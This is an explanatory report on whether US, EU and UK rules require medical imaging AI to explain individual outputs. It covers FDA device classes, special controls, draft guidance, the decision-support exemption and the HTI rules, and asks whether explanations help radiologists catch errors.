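# Explanation requirements for medical imaging AI and whether they have improved oversight

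## Imaging AI, regulatory clearance and what counts as an explanation

Imaging AI is software that uses machine learning to analyse medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Some products find urgent cases so that a doctor reads them sooner; others point out abnormalities or estimate how dangerous they look. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Much of the newer software uses neural networks, which calculate results from a large number of numerical settings without giving reasons that a person could read. Regulators have therefore asked manufacturers to be more open about how their products work, and many people expect explanations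 to help clinicians and regulators catch errors. Whether the requirements have had that effect depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation.

### A flagged head CT

A patient has a CT scan of the head after a fall. The hospital uses BriefCase, a product of the Israeli company Aidoc that the FDA cleared in 2022 to look for bleeding inside the skull. A copy of the scan goes to Aidoc's server, where a neural network analyses it. If the network finds signs of bleeding, a new line appears in a list on the radiologist's desktop, on average about half a minute later. When the radiologist holds the cursor over that line, a small, low-quality grey picture appears, with no markings on the image and the caption "not for diagnostic use". To find out whether the patient is bleeding, and where, the radiologist opens the full scan in the hospital's image archive and reads it as usual. These details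 come from the device summary, the public document that describes a cleared device and the evidence behind the decision, as reproduced in Innolitics's *K221240 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd.* (2022).

Competing products show about as much, or less. The version of Annalise Enterprise for brain bleeds only sends a notification that moves the suspicious scan up the radiologist's worklist (FDA, 2023). Rapid NCCT Stroke sends alerts to the image archive, by email or to a phone, with preview pictures for information only, according to a competitor's device summary (FDA, 2026). The display has also changed little over time. Aidoc's software for blocked brain arteries still produces a pop-up and an unmarked grey preview, though the caption now includes the words "for prioritization only" (FDA, 2026).

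An explanation could add to that bare line of text. The software might outline the suspected bleed or show a saliency map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the scan most influenced the model. It might also retrieve similar scans from its training data or describe the finding in words. Fresh blood and harmless calcium deposits both look bright on CT. An outline could let a radiologist dismiss an alert in seconds if it marked calcium, or help them notice a thin film of blood that a quick look would have missed. But BriefCase displays nothing about a scan it does not flag, so an explanation attached to its alerts would not help with a bleed the software missed.

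### Five kinds of product, three routes to market

BriefCase doesn't outline the bleed because it is a triage device. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define triage software as software that notifies clinicians of urgent images without marking the original image or directing the reader to any particular part of it. FDA's *Product Classification* entry is stricter and excludes any information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. A manufacturer that wanted to outline the bleed would have to market its product as a different type of device.

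The types of software differ in how they would handle a mammogram with a small suspicious spot. Triage software moves the examination up the queue without marking the image. Detection software marks the spot, or several spots, while the radiologist is reading, but recommends no diagnosis. With diagnosis software, the radiologist picks out the spot and the software returns a score or category for how suspicious it looks. Software for detection with diagnosis both marks the spot and characterises it. Autonomous software would issue a result without a clinician reading the image. The established autonomous products are outside radiology. They examine photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and report whether the patient should see a specialist.

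The FDA insists on these boundaries. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to treat detection and diagnosis products as interchangeable, because testing whether software finds lesions differs from testing whether it grades a lesion the user has already found. The boundaries also make it harder to say which products are "explainable". When detection software draws a box around a lung nodule, the box is the output itself. If software flags a scan as containing a bleed and also boxes the location, the box partly explains the flag, because it shows the radiologist where the model found its evidence, but not why it classified that evidence as blood. Counting every box as an explanation therefore yields far more explainable products than counting only those that give reasons.

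A manufacturer can reach the US market by three main routes, depending on the product's risk and whether a similar device is already on sale. The 510(k) route is for products of low to moderate risk that resemble an existing device, known as the predicate. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, and FDA's permission to market it is called a clearance. A novel product of low to moderate risk has no predicate, so its manufacturer files a De Novo request. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, granting the request creates a new class of device, usually with special controls (binding conditions that include testing and labelling), and later manufacturers can use the product as their predicate. High-risk products need premarket approval, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the agency's most stringent type of application.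 FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that premarket approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, whereas 510(k) relies on comparison. FDA created the class for triage software through a De Novo order on 13 February 2018 and wrote it into the regulations two years later (FDA, 2020). Products like BriefCase, whose predicate was an earlier BriefCase, have since entered through 510(k), as have most AI-enabled devices. This affects explanations because a manufacturer whose predicate displayed only a flag can match it without adding an explanation.

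### Disclosure, explanation and faithfulness

A public summary can describe a device in detail without explaining any one of its outputs, as the Annalise summary shows. The company trained its network on more than 200,000 brain CT studies that radiologists had labelled for four types of bleeding. The summary lists the scanner makers, the age, sex and race of the patients in the test set, and the accuracy for each type of bleed. Some of this information can be useful in practice. For blood between the brain and the skull, the software detected 91.4% of cases on thin-slice scans but 82.4% on thicker slices at the same alarm threshold, so a hospital that stores thick slices has reason to be careful. But a radiologist could not work out from these figures why the software had flagged a particular scan.

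Disclosure is information about the device as a whole, such as its training data, test results and limits. An explanation is information about why the model gave its output for a particular image. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly distinguishes "global" explainability, which concerns the whole model, from "local" explainability, which concerns one prediction. The two distinctions are not exactly the same, because a sensitivity figure is disclosure but does not explain how a model works, even globally.

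The distinction also matters legally, because a manufacturer can comply fully with a disclosure rule without ever showing a user an explanation. An explanation mandate, in the strict sense, is a binding rule that users be given explanations, so a regulator's recommendation to provide them does not qualify, however firmly worded.

Even a displayed explanation may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Suppose a network has learned to associate bleeding with breathing tubes, because very ill patients often have both, yet its overlay highlights the bleed. The radiologist finds the overlay sensible and agrees with it. But the overlay hides the network's reliance on tubes, so it doesn't warn the hospital that the software will raise false alarms for patients with tubes and no bleeding, and may miss bleeding in patients without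 tubes.

The risk arises because many explanations come from a second, simpler procedure that approximates the model after the fact. Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. They then applied LIME, a method that uses a simple model to imitate a complex one near a single prediction. The brain regions it highlighted overlapped only partly between networks. The networks may well have learned different ways of reaching similar answers, so the partial overlap does not prove that the explanations were unfaithful. But a clinician cannot tell from the highlighted regions alone whether the networks differ or the explanations are inaccurate.

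### Oversight and the error detection rate

People hope that explanations will improve oversight, so oversight needs a testable definition. Oversight is meaningful when people with the power to act find and correct errors they would otherwise have missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a similar account, which ties effective oversight to less frequent and less severe harm. On that account, success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

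*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides the requirement differently, into four conditions on the person: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A radiologist reading a flagged CT has causal power, because the radiologist writes the report, and presumably has fitting intentions, because the radiologist wants to get it right. Self-control is less certain at the end of a night shift. Explanations bear mainly on epistemic access, which means knowing that something is wrong and what to do about it, so even a perfect explanation would supply just one of the four conditions. The paper suggests only that explanations could arguably help with that condition.

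The error detection rate turns the definition into a number. It is the share of wrong AI outputs that the human reader rejects or corrects. Aidoc's own figures for BriefCase supply a realistic starting point. In a test on 220 past scans, the software flagged 96% of those with bleeding and correctly left alone 95% of those without. Aidoc also reported predictive values, and these imply that it reckoned on bleeding in about 15 scans out of every 100. At that rate, 1,000 scans would include 150 with a bleed, of which BriefCase would flag 144 and miss 6, and 850 without, of which it would wrongly flag 44. That makes 50 errors in 1,000 reads. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the radiologists catch 20 of them:

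error detection rate = errors caught ÷ errors made = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

Overall accuracy would hide this. A reader who accepted every output without looking would be right in 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95%. The readers who caught 20 errors would reach 97% if they never overruled a correct output, which is only two percentage points higher, although the first reader provides no oversight.

The rate of errors caught can also mislead. If all 20 of the errors caught were false alarms, readers failed to catch the 6 bleeds the software missed, and those are the errors most likely to kill someone. Readers who distrust the software can raise the rate by overruling it freely. If they caught 20 errors but overturned 30 correct outputs, they would end with 940 right answers, fewer than the software alone. A study of explanations therefore has to report how many correct outputs readers overturned, and preferably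 which kinds of error they caught.

The main cause of a low error detection rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist may half-notice a bright streak on a scan but dismiss it because the software did not flag the scan. People can also fail to act on correct suggestions. Hildt describes a randomised trial in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more than those who worked alone. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, and some researchers have suggested that dispatchers would have trusted it more if it had, but nobody has studied why they held back. Greater trust is a doubtful goal anyway, because an explanation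 that makes people more willing to believe the software helps when the software is right but does harm when it is wrong. The error detection rate counts only the cases where it is wrong.

Radiologists also cannot detect some errors when they read the image. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that FDA received a petition in October 2025 to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petitioner, Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise Enterprise, argued among other things that radiologists readily detect changes in such software that affect safety, because they can see the images for themselves. FDA rejected the argument. According to Carey, the agency replied that the true state of the disease may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis, and that on a screening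 mammogram a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned in its comment on the petition that failures in radiology AI "may be silent". An overlay cannot supply the result of a biopsy, which limits what any explanation could achieve.

### The five-question test

Whether explanation requirements have improved oversight comes down to five questions:

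1. Does a binding rule require an explanation?
2. Do manufacturers deliver one to the person reading the image?
3. Is the explanation faithful to the model?
4. Does it raise the error detection rate?
5. Does the gain appear in clinical use?

The order matters because a failure at any point weakens the case for everything after it. If no binding rule requires explanations, any benefit comes from manufacturers choosing to provide them, not from regulation. Researchers can still test whether explanations help people read scans, but a good result would then support introducing a rule rather than show that an existing one works. If a rule exists and manufacturers meet it by keeping a document on file, a radiologist looking at a flagged scan is no better off.

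An unfaithful explanation does not reliably let clinicians check the basis for the model's output, and it may make a wrong output look convincing. It may sometimes help by drawing attention to the right part of the image, but a plain marker would do the same. In a reader study, clinicians read the same cases with and without the AI. If explanations do not raise the error detection rate in such a study, and a hospital's results improve after it buys the software, the improvement is more likely to come from a more accurate model or faster reading than from the explanations.

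Success in a reader study does not automatically carry over to clinical practice. These studies often include a much larger share of diseased cases than routine work does, and participants know their answers are being scored. In a busy department, most scans are normal and most outputs are right, so a radiologist who has found nothing wrong with the last two hundred explanations may well stop reading them.

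## What US rules require manufacturers to explain

Five federal instruments affect how much the makers of imaging AI must explain in the United States. Some are law, others are advice, and two deal mainly with other kinds of software. This section compares them by whether each is binding, whom it addresses, and whether it asks for disclosure about the device or an explanation of a particular output.

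| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special controls for radiology software | Yes | Manufacturers | Disclosure to users, and technical documents for FDA |
| Transparency principles of 2024 | No | Chiefly manufacturers | Mostly disclosure, plus the model's logic "when available" |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | No | Companies applying to market AI devices | Disclosure, plus advice on any explanations a company chooses to offer |
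| Decision-support exemption | The statute is, but companies choose whether to use the exemption | Makers of software that does not analyse images | Enough information for a clinician to review the basis of a recommendation |
| Health-record certification rule (HTI-1) | Yes, for developers who want certification, until about the end of 2026 | Developers of certified health-record software | Disclosure |

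### Special controls for radiology software

US law puts every new type of medical device into class III, the highest-risk category, which requires premarket approval. FDA can move a type into class II if special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an order on software that takes measurements from images, requires a product to comply with its special controls to be in class II. A product that doesn't comply falls back into class III, so a manufacturer that left a required warning out of its manual would lose access to the 510(k) route.

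Many of the controls concern labelling, which in US law includes the manual and any other written or graphic material that accompanies the product. The eCFR lists eight labelling items for software that detects abnormalities (section 892.2070 of the regulations) or characterises lesions that a radiologist has found (892.2060). The manufacturer must provide "a detailed description" of the patient population, the reading protocol, the intended user, the inputs and outputs, and the compatible scanners. It must also give operating instructions, warn of "situations in which the device may fail", such as poor image quality, and summarise the performance tests, with separate results for categories such as disease stage and type of equipment.

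The list for triage software (892.2080) is slightly shorter. It omits the reading protocol but adds the accuracy of the algorithm behind the alerts and evidence that the triage works, such as a shorter wait before a clinician reviews an urgent scan. Labelling for software that combines detection with diagnosis (892.2090) must also describe "how the user should interpret the device output", which is the closest the controls come to requiring an explanation. A manufacturer could comply by stating that a score above 80 means a high suspicion of cancer. This general rule would not help a radiologist work out why a particular mammogram scored 85.

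FDA receives more information than users do. The manufacturer's design documents must describe the image analysis algorithm in detail, including "each major component or block" and its limitations, but the controls do not require the manufacturer to share that description with radiologists. The description also covers the device as a whole rather than individual scans, so a reviewer might learn that one network outlines the brain and another searches it for blood, but not which features of a given scan triggered an alarm.

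The binding rule for triage software restricts explanation. Under the eCFR definition, triage software may not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention" to any one spot on the scan, which rules out a saliency map. Detection software exists to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to suspicious areas, so the same coloured patch that would disqualify a product as triage software would help to qualify it as detection software. A written reason that named no location might satisfy the regulation's wording but would still conflict with FDA's stricter product code.

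A company that changed its product's class to add the patch would also need different evidence. Triage software has to get urgent scans reviewed effectively. Detection software has to make readers more accurate, which is probably more expensive to test because clinicians may have to read the cases. The restriction on triage software may help oversight somewhat, since a radiologist has to search all of an unmarked scan, whereas a mark could narrow the search to one spot. But it also prevents triage software from showing where a false alarm came from, although a quick check of false alarms would save more time there than in any other class.

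Manufacturers of detection software, diagnosis software and software that combines the two must show that it improves reader performance. This requirement bears more directly on oversight than any of the labelling duties, because it makes the manufacturer produce evidence about people using the software as well as about the software alone. But readers can improve without overseeing the software. If it is more accurate than radiologists working alone, radiologists who accept its every output will do better than before while catching none of its errors. The controls do not require a manufacturer to report what share of the software's errors readers catch, or to test whether readers do better with an explanation than without one.

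FDA's more recent controls require more disclosure. The 2026 order on measurement software began with a request from Caption Health, whose product estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. FDA granted the request in February 2023 and added the new class to its regulations in June 2026. The manufacturer must describe its training data to FDA, including how people labelled the images. It must also give users the demographics of the test data and the confidence intervals around its results.

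Because the class allows a manufacturer to update the algorithm under a plan that FDA has agreed in advance, the labelling must include a version history and describe how users will be told about changes. FDA identified a risk that users might misunderstand an update and misdiagnose a patient. A version history could help a hospital that notices its measurements drifting after an update, but it would not help a cardiologist decide whether to trust a particular patient's measurement. Like the older classes that FDA declined to exempt in April 2026, this one still requires a 510(k) submission.

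### The 2024 transparency principles

In 2024, the US, Canadian and British regulators agreed on joint principles that mention the reasons behind an output. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as how clearly a company communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Logic means information about how the device reached a result or the basis for a decision. Explainability is how well someone can explain that logic in terms a person can understand.

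This is explanation in the strict sense. The regulators wrote that access to a model's logic helps people "critically assess the device and its output" when making decisions about care. They also listed error detection as one reason for transparency in general, but cited no study showing that transparency helps people detect errors.

In their principles, the regulators call it valuable to provide a model's logic when it is "available and easily understood". A simple program that flags a lung nodule wider than eight millimetres meets both conditions because its maker can state the rule in a sentence, but a neural network that looks for bleeding may meet neither. The regulators therefore ask the most of companies whose products' outputs a clinician could already check, and they do not ask developers to build models whose logic would be available. They also set no test of whether an explanation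 is faithful to the model, so a company could present a plausible overlay as its model's logic without showing that the model works that way.

The principles are not binding. The regulators describe their suggestions as "good practice" and the whole document as a set of considerations. Some of the suggestions are still practical, such as putting warnings on the screen when they are relevant, for example during a high-risk step or when an image has certain features. A company could use this to warn a radiologist that a scan has thicker slices than the scans on which the software performed best. That warning would be disclosure, since it describes a known weakness of the device, but it would reach the radiologist when an error is likely, which a table in a manual seldom does.

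### The January 2025 draft guidance

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives much fuller advice to companies preparing to market any device that uses AI. It is a draft dated 7 January 2025, and its pages are headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Draft – Not for Implementation". FDA notes that "should" means that something is "suggested or recommended, but not required".

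The recommended labelling has fourteen headings. A company should state that the device uses AI, what goes into the model, what the output means, how far the device automates the task, and broadly what kind of model it is. It should describe the development and test data, including sources, study sites and sample sizes, and report performance with confidence intervals for important groups of patients. Other headings cover installation, settings the hospital can change, monitoring after installation, and information for patients.

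Information under the limitations heading might help a clinician catch an error. FDA gives the example of a training set that contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. If this is on the label, a user can be more sceptical when the model outputs that form as the diagnosis. The user still has to remember the label when reviewing the output, and can't tell from it whether the diagnosis is wrong for a particular patient.

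The draft is less demanding than the list's repeated use of the word "explanation" can suggest. For instance, a company should provide an explanation of "what the model output means", but one paragraph in a manual would be enough for every patient. The heading on metrics and visualisations comes closer to asking for explanations of individual outputs. If the software displays extra material to give context to an output, the labelling should explain that material. A company that followed this advice would have to say what the colours mean in any heatmap its product showed, but the advice does not call for a heatmap. Elsewhere, FDA lists heatmaps and overlays among the features that a user may be able to switch off, and asks companies to describe how such settings could affect users' decisions.

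FDA recognises the problem that explanations are supposed to solve. It notes that many models are opaque, rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism, and produce outputs whose logic users may not easily understand. It classes this as a risk for the manufacturer to manage, alongside missing instructions and unclear performance figures.

But FDA warns that explainability tools can "significantly mislead users" and advises companies to validate them. There are at least two things to validate: whether radiologists understand the overlay, and whether it reflects what the model used. A company can test the first by asking radiologists to interpret the overlay, but they cannot determine the second by looking at it. In the earlier example of a network that relied on breathing tubes, users might correctly interpret an overlay highlighting the bleed and still be wrong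 about what the network used.

FDA also states that transparency alone may not control a serious risk. For example, if software tends to miss small bleeds, telling radiologists about this will not recover the bleeds they overlook when a scan arrives without an alert. The manufacturer may have to improve the model or restrict its use. Under the draft, a company that relies on its screen design to control a risk should include a separate analysis of whether the design works. If companies followed this advice, FDA would have evidence about explanations before a product reached hospitals, but only for products that offer explanations.

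The draft also contains a template for a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail. FDA says that model cards "may be a helpful tool to organize information" but does not require them. A completed card would describe the device and be the same for every scan.

The draft is not binding, but companies that want a quick decision have good reason to follow it. Existing law requires the labelling of a prescription device to let a licensed practitioner use it safely for its intended purpose. FDA suggests that clear information about the model and its performance could be one way to meet that requirement, and its reviewers can ask a company for more information before deciding on an application. However, following the draft would mostly mean disclosing information about the product. A company could follow every labelling recommendation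 and still sell a product that gives no reasons for individual results.

FDA has been slow to finish the document. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that FDA will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA moved it to the top-priority list on 1 October 2026, for completion within the next twelve months. It was still a draft then, almost 21 months after FDA published it. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, the director of FDA's device centre, has told a conference that the centre plans to issue the final version.

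Guidance on generative AI, which can write a whole radiology report, is at an earlier stage. FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026, but it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for companies, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI*. Formal draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

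### The decision-support exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 gives companies a reason to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation. It removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell that software without FDA's permission. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists the conditions. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or a discharge summary, and offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations rather than rely primarily on the software.

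FDA's guidance on the statute, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of a program that lists treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The program applies published practice guidelines to the patient's diagnosis and laboratory results, and a kidney specialist can check its suggestions against the guidelines and those results. To support such checks, FDA recommends that companies identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and tell the user when patient data are missing or corrupted. It adds that users will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to their patient.

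Here FDA asks for the reasons behind a particular output. But the statute sets a condition for avoiding regulation, so a company that cannot explain its recommendations breaks no law. FDA regulates its product as a device instead. Companies can also replace FDA's list with another method if it enables independent review. Much of the list is disclosure about the program in general, such as a summary of its approach, which could be "AI/ML techniques", and the results of validation studies. These would help the specialist judge how far to trust the program overall.

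Software that analyses images cannot use the exemption, however good its explanations are. FDA considers it analysis to enhance an image, take a measurement, locate a suspected nodule or run any detection or diagnosis system. Faruq and Deoras note, for example, that software that diagnoses a collection of blood in the brain from near-infrared camera images remains a device. A company would still need FDA's permission to sell chest X-ray software even if the software's explanations were perfectly faithful.

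An alert for a brain bleed would fail the test even if the statute did not mention images, because FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA also reasons that automation bias increases when people are in a hurry, because they cannot properly weigh other information. By this reasoning, displaying an explanation is not enough when clinicians have no time to read it, and this applies to much of the imaging AI that emergency departments use.

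The exclusion does not cover written descriptions of images. FDA accepts both a radiologist's report and a summary of another product's output, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" (CAD is computer-aided detection), as medical information that exempt software may use. If an exempt program recommends a follow-up scan because of those twelve marks, its maker has to let the doctor see that the recommendation is based on them. The maker of the detection software does not have to show why its model placed the marks, so the doctor can trace the reasoning back only to the marks themselves.

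FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Unlike the draft on AI devices, this guidance is final, though still not binding. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA had treated such software as a device because it reads the statute as excluding only programs that offer options. It still reads the statute that way, but no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

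In one of FDA's new examples, a program can take a radiologist's written findings, draft a summary for the report and add a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, provided that a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the same program analyses the image to produce the findings, FDA will regulate it as a device, as before. *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the guidance as an opportunity for large language models, which is plausible for models that work only on text.

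Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. FDA moved its objection to time-critical software from one condition to another, with little practical effect. It also put more emphasis on giving clinicians the information most relevant to the decision and leaving out the rest. That advice is sensible, but companies must still work out how to describe a complex algorithm briefly but fully enough for someone to check its recommendations.

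### The health-record certification rule

Between 2025 and the end of 2026, another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required certain developers to make facts about their predictive tools available to users. ONC certifies electronic health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The requirement came from a rule known as HTI-1, which ONC completed in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

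The rule required developers to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives a sepsis alert as an example of such a tool. The attributes covered who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, specifies that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, by drilling down or through a link. HTI-1 went further here than the special controls, which a manufacturer can satisfy with a manual. But the attributes only described the tool, so they did not include why the alert had sounded for a particular patient.

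HTI-1 covered imaging AI only in limited cases. Its definition of a predictive tool began with "technology that supports decision-making based on algorithms or models", as quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), wording that does not exclude images. But the duty applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of certified health-record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought BriefCase directly from Aidoc, as separate software, would have had no right to the 31 attributes under HTI-1. An image-reading tool that a health-record company built into its certified product could have fallen under the rule.

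In December 2025 ONC proposed HTI-5, which would cut back the certification programme. ONC wrote in its summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that the proposal would "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons were that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI. In a February 2026 letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General likened the cards to a nutrition label (California Attorney General, 2026).

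The same doubt about usefulness applies to explanations. But the duty had been in force for only about a year when ONC made the proposal, which is a short time to show that this kind of information prevents errors. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the cards could have helped.

ONC retreated on much of the proposal but kept the cut to AI disclosure. It had planned to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that it scaled the plan back significantly in the final rule of 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final version drops 14 criteria and revises seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the end of the model cards among the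 main changes, and Nonalgorithmic adds that the duty to manage risks ends with them. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the disclosure duty will have lasted two years.

### Does the US have an explanation mandate?

A company can comply with every binding US rule for imaging AI without giving users reasons for individual outputs. For example, FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, which gives users only an alert and an unmarked preview.

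As with triage software, US rules do not require the manufacturer of software that combines detection with diagnosis to explain why the model drew the boxes in its output. The manufacturer must tell users how to interpret the output, and the general law on labelling requires enough information for safe use. Together, these duties could be read as a demand for explanation, but the manufacturer can meet both with a manual finished before the software analyses any of the hospital's patients.

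The decision-support statute offers the best textual support for the claim that US rules require explanations, because it refers to the basis of a recommendation, but its first condition excludes image analysis. The 2024 principles recommend explaining a model's logic but are not binding. US rules do require manufacturers of imaging AI to disclose information about their products and, for several classes of device, to show that readers perform better with the software. These disclosures can support oversight by showing hospitals where a product is weak. How much of the information reaches the public depends on what manufacturers include in their device summaries.

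FDA could go further without new legislation, because it writes the special controls for each new device class and could include a duty to explain if it judged one necessary for safety. It would then have to decide how manufacturers should prove that their explanations are faithful. If the rule required only an overlay, companies could comply by displaying the kind of tool that FDA has warned can mislead.

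## What European and British rules require

European Union law comes closer than any US rule to requiring explanations. Under the AI Act of 2024, the makers of high-risk AI must design it so that users can interpret its outputs and oversee it effectively. But these duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, so nobody can yet measure their effect on oversight. For now, the main European law on imaging AI is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which requires makers to disclose much less about how a product works.

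### How imaging AI becomes high-risk

Whether medical software is high-risk under the AI Act depends on device law. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment before sale. For medical devices, a notified body does this assessment. It is an organisation designated by a national government to check manufacturers' evidence.

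*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It rises to class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess software in all three classes. A program that marks lung nodules is therefore at least class IIa, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act, like almost all imaging AI.

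If legislators moved a type of software down to class I, where most manufacturers certify their own products, that software would leave the AI Act's high-risk category without any change to the Act itself.

### Interpretable outputs and human oversight

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers (normally hospitals, for imaging AI) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The manufacturer must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Much of this is the kind of disclosure that the US special controls already require.

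Two items in the list go further, requiring the instructions to describe any capability the system has to provide information "relevant to explain its output" and to give users information that helps them interpret the output. Both apply only "where applicable". A manufacturer would have to describe a saliency map if its software displays one, but could argue that it has nothing to describe if the software displays no explanation.

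What Article 13 requires therefore depends on the word "interpret", which the Act does not define. On a narrow reading, the manual would only need to give a general rule about what high scores mean, as under the US controls. A broader reading would require some indication of why a particular mammogram scored high. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, support the broader reading to some extent, since they state that deployers should understand how a system works. But the narrow reading fits the listed items better, because a legislator who wanted reasons for every output would be unlikely to have written "where applicable".

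Article 14 deals with the person doing the checking. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
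- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Some of these requirements are easy to meet in software that flags brain bleeds, since the radiologist can already ignore an alert and write a different report. Awareness of automation bias is harder to design for. A warning in the manual might satisfy an assessor, but a radiologist who has read it can still defer to the software during a night shift. The article allows manufacturers to do more, such as withholding the software's result until the radiologist has recorded a first impression, but doesn't require it.

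Article 26 adds duties for hospitals, which US device rules largely do not regulate. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover more of what an overseer needs than explanations could, because they also address the overseer's power to intervene and the conditions they work in.

### The right to an explanation

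Article 86 explicitly requires explanations, but for the person affected by a decision rather than the clinician. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

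The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes software for recruitment, credit scoring and some public services. Imaging AI usually becomes high-risk through device law, under Annex I, so a patient whose cancer the software missed would normally have no claim under Article 86. EU data-protection law entitles people to some information about the logic of decisions that software takes alone, but it usually won't cover a diagnosis that a radiologist has reviewed and signed.

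Some imaging software might fall under one entry in Annex III, "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", because software that moves a head CT up the reading list arguably sorts emergency patients. The phrase more naturally describes software that ranks people arriving at an emergency department, and the point is unsettled. The 2026 amendments specify which assessment procedure products covered by both annexes should follow, so legislators did expect some products to fall under both.

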